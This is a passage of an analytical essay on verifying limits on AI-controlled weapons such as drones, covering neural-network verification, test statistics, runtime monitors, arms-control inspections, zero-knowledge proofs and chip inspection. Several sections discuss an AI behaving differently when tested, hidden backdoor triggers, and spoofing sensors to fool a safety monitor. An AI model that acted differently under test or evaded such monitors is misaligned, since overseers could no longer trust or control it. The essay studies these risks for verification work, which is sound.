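However, the size of the network is a poor guide to what the proofs cover. A typical problem is to determine whether small changes to the pixels of one correctly classified photograph could change the network's answer. A proof about one photograph of a truck doesn't cover the same truck photographed from the other side. In one set of problems, the changes came from moving the camera, and the best programs proved 93 of 100 properties. But the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a drone flying at 50 metres a second covers in 0.2 millionths of a second.

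The problems closest to the drone's task involved a simplified object detector. The winner proved 66 of 72 properties, each of which required the network to keep detecting an object despite small changes to the picture. The pictures were only 52 pixels square, while small recognition models commonly take pictures 640 pixels square, which have about 150 times as many pixels. On three networks that recognise traffic signs, no program proved any of the 45 properties, and the winner found counterexamples to 36.

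Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then tends to be less accurate. One network in the competition, trained to withstand changes of about 3% in every pixel value, classified 57% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Its developers could prove that the answer was both correct and stable for 35% of them. An armed force is unlikely to accept such a network for choosing targets, and its rivals should not want it to.

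The programs also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 entrants, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many also assume exact arithmetic, but a drone's chip rounds its results, so a borderline case may come out differently in flight. A Verifier should ask for a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require such proofs eventually.

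### Rules that nobody can write in pixels

To prove that a weapon will "never engage a civilian", the owner would have to say which pictures show civilians. No state has such a definition, and neither does the law of war. Whether someone is a lawful target can depend on what they are doing and which organisation they belong to. From 500 metres up, a farmer with a spade and a soldier with a rifle may produce the same picture. A network that receives only the picture must then give the same output for both, so neither training nor proof could make it follow the rule.

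Competition problems avoid this difficulty by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled. A proof then shows that the network is consistent near that picture, but it does not settle how the network should treat pictures that nobody has labelled.

A precise rule can still be wrong. Katz and colleagues tested the rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow, and found that 35 networks could break it. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable because the system was designed to favour repeating its previous advice, so the fault was in the rule.

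Parties to a treaty could agree on a substitute rule, such as "never release if the recognition model gives more than a 1% chance that a person is in the picture". An inspector could check for that rule in the code. But the model might give only a 0.5% chance when the picture shows a person crouching, and the rule would then not prevent release. Baker and colleagues write that, for data centres, verifying a technical rule still leaves open whether the rule achieves the policy's purpose.

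### The dispute over guaranteed safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful about formal guarantees. The group, which includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wants developers of dangerous AI to provide the sort of quantified assurance that society expects for aircraft and nuclear power stations. Their approach would combine a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a proof that the AI meets the specification according to that model.

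They acknowledge that "harm" is vague and has disputed edge cases. One of their answers is to specify the behaviour of the whole system. For example, an engineer can say what it means for a self-driving car to avoid a collision without defining what a pedestrian looks like to the camera. Another is to use a trained network as the definition. In a small example from VNN-COMP, one network generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance and a second estimates the distance from the picture. The property to be proved is that the two distances roughly agree. The leading programs proved it in 8 cases out of 21 and found counterexamples in 12. But the proofs cover only pictures that the first network can generate, which may not include pictures of a real vehicle under a camouflage net.

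Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, objects that any such proof applies only to a simplified model of the world. He warns against expecting "strong guarantees that drones will never harm people". Another critic, Tom Dietterich, argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which quotes both objections, replies that a model can be useful without being exact. It might say only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and a proof based on that limit holds for every temperature below it. Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for allowing for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

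(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a drone's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any second, a guarantee for a 20-minute flight would hold with a probability of at least 89%, and a guarantee for ten seconds with at least 99.9%. Short guarantees are therefore much easier to defend, but someone still has to justify the value of the error rate ε, which an enemy trying to deceive the drone will increase.

The two sides disagree less about weapons than their language suggests. The reply to the critics concedes that the approach suits well-understood systems, such as electrical grids, better than problems that depend on what individual people do. Targeting people is one of those problems. Dickson is therefore right to doubt a proof that a weapon will never harm civilians, but Dalrymple and colleagues are right that a proof can cover simpler limits on the whole machine, such as where it may fly.

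An owner might instead try to explain how the model reaches its decisions. Fujimoto and Benz judge that research on the inner workings of neural networks does not yet produce conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept. The owner's remaining option is to test the model.

### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose that a weapon breaks the rule with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

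p = 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the rate were 0.1% or higher, the chance of seeing no failures in that many trials would be less than 5%.

If 500 drones flew 20 missions each, a rate just under 0.1% would still allow about ten violations in the 10,000 flights. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the owner would need 3 million clean trials. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a self-driving car which completes a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is rather generous, because a car that failed once in a million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of completing a million miles safely.

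The calculation also applies only to conditions like those of the test. Three thousand flights over a dry range in summer provide little evidence of how the weapon would behave in snow or smoke, or when an enemy has painted a bus to look like an armoured vehicle. The calculation is valid only if the weapon behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in official emissions tests than on the road. American rules allowed such cars to emit about 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that a Volkswagen Jetta and a Passat met the limit on rollers in a laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. In 2015 the company admitted that it had programmed the engine computer to recognise the official test. According to the US Environmental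 Protection Agency, the software did this using measurements such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure. It ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had software of this kind.

More laboratory tests would not have exposed the fraud, since the cars would have passed those too. The researchers found the discrepancy because they could drive an ordinary car somewhere the manufacturer had not prepared for. A Verifier cannot test a rival's drone in a real war, and the drone could distinguish a test from a war by its location, the date or whether it was carrying a live bomb. A trained model can contain a similar switch, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that someone could plant one that is extremely hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

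### A monitor that can overrule the model

When engineers cannot prove that a complex controller is safe, they can use runtime assurance. A small monitor checks what the controller is about to do and switches to a simple backup if necessary. Only the monitor and the backup have to be proved correct, so the owner can replace the complex controller without redoing the proof.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version called the black-box simplex architecture. Its monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety from where the system would be in a couple of steps. If not, the backup takes over at once. The monitor does not check whether the complex controller will always behave well.

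Suppose the example drone must not cross a border. It flies at 50 metres a second, and its backup makes a level turn banked at 45 degrees, which has a radius of about 255 metres. A drone heading straight for the border needs that distance to turn away. If the monitor checks ten times a second and looks two steps ahead, the drone covers another 10 metres in that time. The backup must therefore take over at least 265 metres from the border, plus a margin for wind and errors in the measured position. Until then, the AI may steer without restriction.

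For a weapon release, the backup is even simpler, because it only has to leave the circuit open. The monitor could sit where a checkpoint would, but it would judge a command by the circumstances as well as by who sent it. What it can enforce depends on what it can measure:

| Bound | What the monitor has to know | Can a small monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Release only inside an agreed area | The drone's position | Yes, with a position sensor that the Verifier trusts |
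| Release only between agreed times | The time | Yes, with its own clock |
| No more than two releases per flight | How many have occurred | Yes |
| Fire only at incoming missiles | The object's speed, height and course | Partly, since many anti-ship missiles fly about as fast as an airliner |
| Do not switch targets after the link fails | Whether the vehicle ahead is the same one | No, but it can limit where the weapon may strike |
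| Never engage a civilian | Who the people below are | No |

To enforce the rule about civilians, the monitor would need its own recognition model, and the owner would then have to prove properties of that model instead.

Even the easy cases depend on accurate sensor data. A satellite-navigation receiver accepts false signals, so an enemy or the drone's owner could make the monitor register the drone as inside the agreed area when it is outside. If the monitor blocks every weapon release when it loses the satellite signal, an enemy can disable the weapon with a jammer, though blocking is safer for everyone else.

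A monitor is useful even alongside a proof. The proof about the border holds only if the drone can turn as tightly as the engineers assumed, and a monitor can detect when it turns more widely. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore went too far in saying that a monitor would be pointless if its designers really believed they had a guarantee. The same commenter thought monitoring an excellent idea, but called it "risible" to claim that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties.

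Nobody can prove that the loitering munition will recognise the chosen vehicle, but a monitor could enforce a weaker guarantee about distance. Suppose the link fails ten seconds before impact and the vehicle can travel at 22 metres a second. The vehicle must then be within 220 metres of where the operator last saw it, and the monitor could make the munition turn away from anything outside that circle. The monitor would have to act before the final dive, when the munition can no longer turn in time. It would not protect other vehicles inside the circle, such as a school bus.

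## Proving compliance without revealing the design

Every method so far requires the owner of the example drone to reveal something, such as a wiring diagram, a chip, a program or a model. A rival can use the same information to check the bound and to plan an attack on the drone. This transparency-security tradeoff is the main reason Harack and colleagues expect states to refuse a hardware inspection. They suggest easing it with ideas from nuclear arms control, either the equipment that inspectors used on missiles in the 1980s or newer proposals for checking warheads. Whether that would work for a drone depends on what the equipment measures.

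### What an inspector would learn beyond the bound

To check the bound, an inspector needs to know what can make the release circuit close. With the drone's covers off, the inspector would see a good deal more:

| What the inspector sees | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|
| Antennas and radio filters | Work out which frequencies to jam |
| Camera and lens | Estimate how far the drone can see, and design camouflage or decoys |
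| Recognition model | Search for pictures that fool it |
| Navigation receiver | Find out whether it would accept false signals |
| Battery and motors | Estimate the drone's range, and so where its launch sites must be |
| Part numbers | Identify the suppliers and try to cut them off |

Revealing a single design detail can make a drone much easier to jam. Suppose a rival knows only that the drone's radio uses some part of a band 100 megahertz wide, and an inspector notices a filter that passes just 5 megahertz. The rival's jammer no longer has to cover the whole band, so it can put 20 times as much power into the frequencies the radio uses. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the same jammer would work from about 4.5 times as far away (the square root of 20).

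According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how much of it goes beyond what the agreement requires, and what rivals can find out for themselves. If a type of drone has crashed behind enemy lines a hundred times, inspecting its hardware would reveal little that the enemy doesn't already know. Inspecting a new type that has never left its base could reveal much more. An inspection might also expose a weakness, such as an ordinary receiver in a supposedly jam-proof drone.

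When a state obstructs inspectors, a Verifier cannot easily tell whether it is hiding a banned weapon or protecting other secrets. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers.

Small disclosures can also reveal secrets when combined. In *Proving the Negative*, which is about monitoring AI data centres, Daley (2026) warns that a series of harmless-looking reports can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival can store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. His warning applies to weapons too, because monthly fingerprint checks on the drone's software would reveal how often its owner changes it. Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears such inferences shares less, so the other side becomes less certain and demands more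 access. He wants monitoring that separates the evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the inspectors collected and kept.

### How inspectors told one missile from another

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, so Fujimoto and Benz go too far in describing them as externally identical. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed that inspectors could recognise an SS-20 launcher by its six axles. But the missiles travelled in sealed canisters. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators feared that an SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20, according to an official history republished in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation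 Detection Equipment*.

An SS-25 carried one nuclear warhead and an SS-20 carried three, so the pattern of neutrons outside the canister was different. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed in December 1989, sets out the procedure:

1. The Soviet side presented nine canisters of each type, and the Americans chose two of each.
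2. The two sides recorded the neutrons at 57 points on a grid below each canister, at nine points along the top and at seven up one side. They could add up to 24 more points below.
3. The Americans chose one canister of each type for the Soviet side to open, and confirmed by eye that it held the right missile.
4. At later inspections, the team measured up to 14 points on each canister. If every reading was within 50% of the SS-25's, the missile passed.
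5. If any reading was further off, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Even if all the missiles passed, the inspectors could pick one canister for opening.

If the SS-25's reading at a given point was 40, for example, anything from 20 to 60 would pass. This loose test was enough because the inspectors only had to tell one warhead from three. The inspectors saw all the readings. The Soviet Union could accept this because a few neutron counts taken outside a canister reveal little about how a warhead works.

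At the factory in Votkinsk, where Soviet workers still assembled SS-25s, the inspectors instead checked the length of the missile's second stage. The two missiles had similar first stages and left in similar canisters and railcars, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan to measure the missile inside its railcar. Each dot in its image covered 7.2 millimetres, so the 20-centimetre difference spanned about 28 dots.

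X-rays reveal far more than neutron counts do, so the 1989 memorandum limited what the X-ray machines could image. If Soviet inspectors installed one at the American plant in Magna, Utah, its resolution could be no better than 10 millimetres. Its design also had to prevent it from imaging any part of a missile that the parties had agreed to exclude.

CargoScan still caused a crisis. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents and operating procedures before anyone could use it. In February 1990 they objected to several things, including the storage of scans on magnetic tape. On 1 March the Americans asked to scan a railcar, and the Soviets refused. After the railcar had stood under guard for eight days, Soviet officials moved it out and let the Americans look inside the canister, but two more missiles left that day without a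 scan. The US Secretary of State protested to his Soviet counterpart, and experts from both countries agreed on changes after five days at the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the protest was believed to be the highest-level complaint ever made about the treaty.

An inspector who keeps a scan on magnetic tape can study it later for things the treaty never mentioned. The next treaty, START, avoided the issue. Its inspectors at Votkinsk could measure vehicles and look into canisters but could not take X-rays, according to DTRA, the American defence agency that handles such inspections.

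The INF equipment would not distinguish a compliant drone from a non-compliant one. An extra warhead emits neutrons whatever its owner does, but the drone's forbidden control path to the bomb might be a few lines of code, which X-rays do not show. It might also be a copper track a tenth of a millimetre wide, which CargoScan would have missed. A scanner with high enough resolution to find that track would also record the rest of the circuit board.

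Using the same detector to show that something is *not* nuclear does carry over. Sandia Lab News reports that the governments later approved the INF neutron equipment for START and New START, where inspectors used it to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023) describes how the United Nations research institute rehearsed a similar check for an imagined agreement to remove nuclear weapons from storage sites. An ordinary crate has no nuclear secrets, so its owner loses little by letting someone measure it. The drone's owner likewise loses little by letting someone inspect a separate release controller.

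### Information barriers

Some measurements are too revealing for an inspector to see. An information barrier is equipment that takes such a measurement but shows the inspector only an agreed result, usually a green or red light.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from weapons, without learning its shape or exact composition. Detectors would measure the radiation, and a computer sealed off from the inspectors would compare the results with agreed limits. One limit was on the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which is low in material made for weapons. If the limit is 0.1, containers with ratios of 0.06 and 0.09 both produce a green light, and the inspector cannot tell them apart. Laboratories demonstrated working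 equipment, but the agency never used it for inspections under an agreement.

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it make any, so Britain had a legal duty to keep weapon designs secret. In a 2009 exercise the two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played a state with nuclear weapons, the British played inspectors from a state without them, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. Engineers from both countries designed an information barrier together so that each side had reason to trust it.

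Such barriers often have a test mode, in which the equipment displays its full readings of a sample that is not secret so that inspectors can see that it works. The equipment then switches to barrier mode for the secret object.

An information barrier for the example drone could be a box that plugs into the AI module and the release controller, measures the electrical resistance between every pair of contacts, and shows a green light if no path connects them. The inspector would learn nothing about the rest of the wiring, but the barrier would not make the test any better at finding a hidden route. For example, a transistor that joins two wires only on command looks like a gap when the power is off. The box could switch the drone on and send it imitation release commands, but it could never try every sequence.

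The nuclear version had a related weakness. Any large enough lump of weapons-grade plutonium would turn the light green, even if it had never been part of a bomb. To recognise an actual warhead, inspectors would have to compare it with another warhead.

### A comparison that gives nothing away

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to do this without taking any measurements that must be kept secret. They took the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the underlying data.

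Neutrons from a generator pass through the warhead to a row of detectors behind it. Fewer get through dense parts than through gaps, so the counts form a rough picture of the inside, which the owner has to keep secret. Before the test, therefore, the owner loads each detector with enough counts to fill in the picture. If the parties have agreed on a total of 1,000, the numbers might be:

| Detector behind | Loaded in advance | Neutrons through a true warhead | Total |
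|---|---|---|---|
| A dense part | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| A lighter part | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| A gap | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals. For a true warhead they are all about 1,000, which the inspector knew beforehand. If the owner has replaced the dense part with something lighter that lets 350 neutrons through, the first detector shows about 1,150.

Neutron counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of their average. A total of 1,000 varies by about 32, so a count of 1,150 is too high by almost five times the usual variation, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The variation could also reveal information about the warhead's design. If the owner loaded exactly 800 counts every time, only the 200 neutrons passing through the warhead would vary, by about 14, and an inspector who repeated the test could work out that roughly 200 had come through.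 The owner therefore has to let the loaded number also vary at random, by about the square root of 800. The total then varies by √(800 + 200), or about 32, behind every part of the warhead.

A dishonest owner might load the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set to use on a reference warhead and which on the warhead under test. If both sets are loaded to pass the fake, the reference warhead fails. If the owner loads one set for each warhead, the inspector will swap them half the time, which exposes the cheating. The probability of cheating five times without being caught is therefore 1/2⁵, or about 3%.

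The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, with Goldston, Glaser and the detector specialist Francesco d'Errico, published an experiment. They arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in a pattern, fired fast neutrons through it, and counted the bubbles that neutrons produced in detectors filled with tiny droplets. The totals were equal across the detectors when the pattern matched the reference, and showed the change when the researchers rearranged the cubes. The detectors had no electronics that could secretly record an image of the cubes.

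This is good evidence that the physics works, though a few metal cubes are much simpler than a warhead. It does not show that the method would work for weapons that differ in their software.

### What would a drone be compared with?

The warhead test shows that two objects are the same, so it needs a reference object that the inspector already trusts. For warheads, a reasonable way to get one is for the inspector to pick a missile at random from those on alert and use its warhead. A state that relies on those missiles to deter an attack is unlikely to have put fakes on them.

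This reasoning fails for the drone because a genuine drone can still break the bound. A drone picked at random from an air base is certainly genuine, but every drone on the base might have the same hidden route from the AI to the bomb, and they would all match the reference. The warhead case avoids this problem because the inspector wants to establish only that the warhead is genuine.

Someone would therefore have to examine one drone thoroughly and find that it complies before the others could be compared with it. The INF inspectors did something similar when they had one canister of each type opened. But neutrons pass through a memory chip in the same way whatever program it holds, so someone would also have to check the software, even if the drones matched perfectly.

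Comparison can therefore extend trust from one drone to others of the same design, but only if the first drone is already trusted. The owner needs to establish that initial trust by proving something about the design itself.

### Proving something about a secret design

Cryptographers can prove that a design complies without revealing it if the design is a computer file. The owner first makes a cryptographic commitment, a short string that hides the file's contents but lets others check later that the owner hasn't changed the file. One way to make the string is to compute a fingerprint of the file together with a long random number. Without the random number, a rival who suspected that the drone used one of a thousand processors could try them all and see which gave the right fingerprint.

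The owner then proves that the committed design isolates the AI from the release circuit. For wiring, the owner can do this by marking each part of the drone with 1 if the AI could influence it and 0 if not. The AI module gets a 1 and the release controller a 0. If no wire carries signals from a part marked 1 to a part marked 0, then no chain of wires leads from the AI to the controller.

To turn this into arithmetic, take any two parts. Let w be 1 if a wire carries signals from the first to the second, and 0 otherwise. Let a be the first part's mark and b the second's. The owner computes

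w × a × (1 − b),

which is 1 for a forbidden wire and 0 in every other case. A wire from the AI module to the flight computer, both marked 1, gives 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. A wire from the flight computer to the release controller gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the design fails.

The owner wants to prove that all the results are 0 without showing which wires exist. Some commitments let anyone add up the hidden numbers, or multiply them by known ones, without opening them. The proof can then go as follows:

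1. The owner commits to every wire, mark and result.
2. The Verifier sends back a large random number for each result.
3. Both sides multiply each hidden result by its random number and add everything up, still without opening anything.
4. The owner opens only the total, which has to be 0.

If only one result is 1, the total equals its random number, which is almost certainly not 0. If there are several forbidden wires, their random numbers could cancel out only by luck. In either case, if the arithmetic uses numbers up to about 2⁶¹, the chance that the total is 0 is roughly one in two billion billion. The owner also has to prove that the marks and wires are all 0 or 1 and that the multiplications are correct, which takes further, similar checks.

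A drone with 1,000 parts has 999,000 ordered pairs of parts, so the proof involves about two million multiplications. Since 2021, cryptographers have published systems that handle millions of multiplications a second, so this proof would take seconds. The Verifier would learn roughly how many parts the drone has, but the owner can hide this by adding dummy parts to the list.

The method works only if the AI has no electrical route to the controller. If release messages reach the controller through the secret flight computer, a forbidden wire exists, and the design is safe only because the controller checks signatures. The owner then has to prove that the program satisfies the isolation property whatever the AI sends it.

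### How large a proof the software can handle

It is easier to prove in zero knowledge that a program can do something than that it cannot. In 2023 Santiago Cuéllar and colleagues proved that they knew how to exploit flaws in older versions of real programs, including the Heartbleed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, without revealing how. One run of the program was enough to prove this, but the drone's owner has to cover every possible run. That requires a formal proof that the Verifier can check without reading it.

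Ning Luo and colleagues built a system for this in 2022. Verification software often encodes the claim that a program can go wrong as a huge logical formula, then shows that nothing can satisfy it. Luo's system proves in zero knowledge that the second step is correct, revealing only the size of the proof. They tested it on standard problems that included Linux device drivers and cryptographic code from Intel. Device drivers are a fair comparison for a release controller because they are small programs that operate hardware.

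In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh presented zkPi, which does the same for proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Given 4.5 minutes for each theorem, zkPi handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library but only 14.1% of those in its much larger mathematical library. Many of these theorems are short, whereas the first proof that the seL4 kernel is correct would fill thousands of pages. A system with zkPi's limits therefore could not come close to proving a whole operating system correct. A checkpoint with a few hundred lines of code is a more realistic target, though its proof might still have to be split into many small steps.

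A more general approach is to run an ordinary proof-checking program inside a "zero-knowledge virtual machine", which produces evidence that the program ran correctly. Blockchain companies have made these machines much faster. In May 2025 one of them, Succinct, reported that its system had proved the processing of 93% of a sample of 10,000 Ethereum blocks in under 12 seconds each, using a cluster of graphics cards. Because blockchain data is public, many of these systems save time by leaving out the steps that would keep it hidden, despite the name. A treaty version would have to put those steps back. Auditors have found errors in such systems that would have let someone prove a false statement.

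Speed is therefore unlikely to be an obstacle for the drone's owner, at least for a small controller. The owner could spend a week on the proof, because each version of the program needs it only once. It is harder to write the formal proof in the first place and to agree with the Verifier on exactly what it has to show.

### The gap between the description and the drone

A zero-knowledge proof about a design applies only to the file that the owner committed to. The owner could commit to a safe design, prove it safe, and then build a different drone. Better cryptography does not help, because the proof does not cover the physical drone, and someone still has to show that the drone matches the file.

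Commitments can make this check less revealing. Suppose the owner divides the drawing of a circuit board into 10,000 small squares and commits to each one separately. The Verifier names some squares, the owner opens only those, and an inspector compares them with X-ray pictures of the same spots on a real board. If a hidden wire crosses 50 squares and the Verifier picks 300 at random, the chance of hitting the wire is

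1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%.

The owner has then revealed 3% of the board. More squares would catch more cheats and give away more of the design.

The Verifier can do better by choosing squares that form a ring around the release controller, since any wire to the controller has to cross that ring. If the ring contains 200 squares, the owner reveals 2% of the board and the X-rays show every extra wire to the controller, provided that they capture all the board's layers. This method doesn't detect radio links or check what is inside the chips.

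The ring is another version of Mittelsteadt's verification zone. If the owner has put the release function in a simple, separate controller, inspectors can read its program openly and need no cryptography. Zero-knowledge proofs would help most with drones already in service, whose release code is mixed with secret flight software. But their hardware is also the hardest to match to a file without opening everything.

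### Confidential computing and a neutral facility

The parties could avoid elaborate proofs by running the checking program on a computer that both trust. Confidential computing keeps data in a protected part of a processor, called an enclave, where even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read it. The owner uses remote attestation to confirm that the enclave holds the agreed checking program, and only then sends it the encrypted design. The Verifier relies on the same attestation when it accepts the program's answer.

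An enclave is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the checker runs almost normally. But both sides have to trust the processor, and researchers with physical access to a machine have repeatedly broken commercial enclaves, so neither the owner nor a careful Verifier would trust an enclave in the other's building.

That is a reason to put the computer somewhere neutral. For rules about AI in data centres, Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that rival states verify together and that can run computations on secret data. For devices such as drones, they say that checking which model is loaded would probably require physical access, and so a neutral setting for the hardware too. The two could share a building, and a visit might go like this:

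1. Both parties inspect the building and its equipment, and agree on the list of tests.
2. The Verifier picks a drone from those in service, and the owner delivers it with the encrypted design.
3. A computer in the building checks that the committed design meets the bound.
4. Staff whom both sides have accepted compare the drone with the design.
5. The building's staff announce "pass" or "fail", destroy their records in front of both parties, and return the drone.

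This approach is the most promising for a secret drone because the design and the machine are in the same place, so someone can compare them. It can still leak the design if the Verifier may choose new questions on each visit, since even 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities. The parties should therefore fix the questions in advance. The staff also see the inside of the drone, and a rival could recruit one of them.

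States may find it hard to let a rival's representatives wait in the next room while technicians take a new weapon apart, but they have accepted comparable risks before. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and let inspectors get close to secret equipment. He also finds that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed a weaker one. The two countries allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the more important long-range ones. A neutral facility could likewise begin with an old type of drone that has few secrets left.

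No method will settle how much doubt a government should tolerate. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical measurement, and the treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. Similarly, the owner of a drone could give a flawless zero-knowledge proof and still lose the argument over how many drones the Verifier may pick.

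### Civilian devices

The tradeoff is much milder when the device is not a weapon. Harack and colleagues chose weapons as their hardest case and expect that other approaches may be reasonable for civilian devices. The maker of an insulin pump, for example, may want to show that its AI can recommend a dose but can never exceed a limit that a separate circuit enforces. In the United States, the maker can give the design to the Food and Drug Administration, which may not publish trade secrets and has no interest in copying or attacking the pump. The agency's engineers can read the circuit diagram and the code, ask questions, and refuse approval if the answers are poor, so the maker has little use for a zero-knowledge proof.

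However, confidential access to a device's description does not ensure that the device matches it. When Volkswagen applied for approval of its cars, American rules required it to describe any software that reduced their pollution controls, but the company left out the software that detected tests. Regulators therefore approved the cars based on a false description.

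## Trusting the chips and the inspection equipment

Like the proofs for seL4 and VRASED, any proof about the release controller's program assumes that the processor works as specified. If the processor contained a few extra circuits, it could run the approved program correctly for years and then release the bomb when it received a certain signal. The program's fingerprint would still match, and nobody would find a mistake in the proof.

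Harack and colleagues consider hardware fairly easy to verify in general, because people can open it and look. They make an exception for advanced chips:

1. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors (tiny switches) spread across dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip.
2. A technician can photograph one layer under a microscope, remove it and photograph the next, but nobody can use the chip afterwards.
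3. Nobody knows how to prove that two chips are identical, so taking dozens apart does not guarantee that the next one is sound.
4. Inspectors could watch the factory make the chips, but the leading manufacturers and designers would not want a rival to see their methods.

Harack and colleagues also doubt that the layer-by-layer method would work on a whole advanced chip. Their doubt does not extend to simple chips with large features, which people have imaged reliably. They do not say how advanced a chip can be before the method stops working, though experiments give some idea.

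### Finding altered circuits under a microscope

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial on chips of four generations. Chip makers name each generation by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer chips that have smaller parts. One team made ten changes to each chip at random positions by adding or replacing logic cells, which are small groups of transistors that each carry out one logical operation. The other team had to find the changes without knowing what or where they were. Of the 3.4 million cells in the four chips, 40 were wrong.

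Nobody can add a circuit to a finished chip, so the first team altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. Each mismatch between file and chip simulated a change made at the factory. To search for these mismatches, the second team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and took thousands of electron-microscope pictures of the lowest layers, where the cells are. A program then compared every cell with the file.

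| Chip generation | Changes found | False alarms | Area imaged | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 of 10 | 136 | 2.1 mm² | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 10 of 10 | 6 | 1.8 mm² | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 10 of 10 | 15 | 1.1 mm² | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 360 | 1.0 mm² | 36 hours |

All three missed changes were replaced cells on the newest chip. Dirt caused many of the false alarms, since a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells at that scale. The researchers expect a clean room and a better microscope to improve the results.

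A few hundred false alarms are manageable if someone re-examines each flagged cell, but the parties should agree beforehand on how to do that. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper on monitoring data centres, Cankaya warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if the Verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation.

The trial shows that destructive inspection works well on small chips of the 40-nanometre generation and older, and takes about two days per chip. It would be much less practical for the drone's AI module. At the rate for the 28-nanometre chip, an AI processor of 100 square millimetres would take one microscope about five months for the lowest layers alone. The trial did not test for changes confined to the wiring above those layers.

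It also assumed that the design could be trusted and that only the factory might tamper with the chip. But the drone's owner could supply a design file that already includes the extra circuit, and the chip would then match the file. Someone therefore has to examine the design as well, which is feasible for a small processor but not for one with billions of transistors.

### How much of a chip X-rays can show

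X-rays pass through a chip, so it may be possible to check a chip with them and still use it afterwards. In 2024 researchers at a Swiss laboratory produced a three-dimensional X-ray image of part of a modern chip at a record resolution of 4 nanometres. But they had cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres across, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, and collecting the data took 40 hours.

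The same laboratory had earlier mounted a whole 16-nanometre chip without cutting out a sample. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* describes a coarse scan of a larger area, followed by a detailed image of a region 40 micrometres across. The detailed image took about two days.

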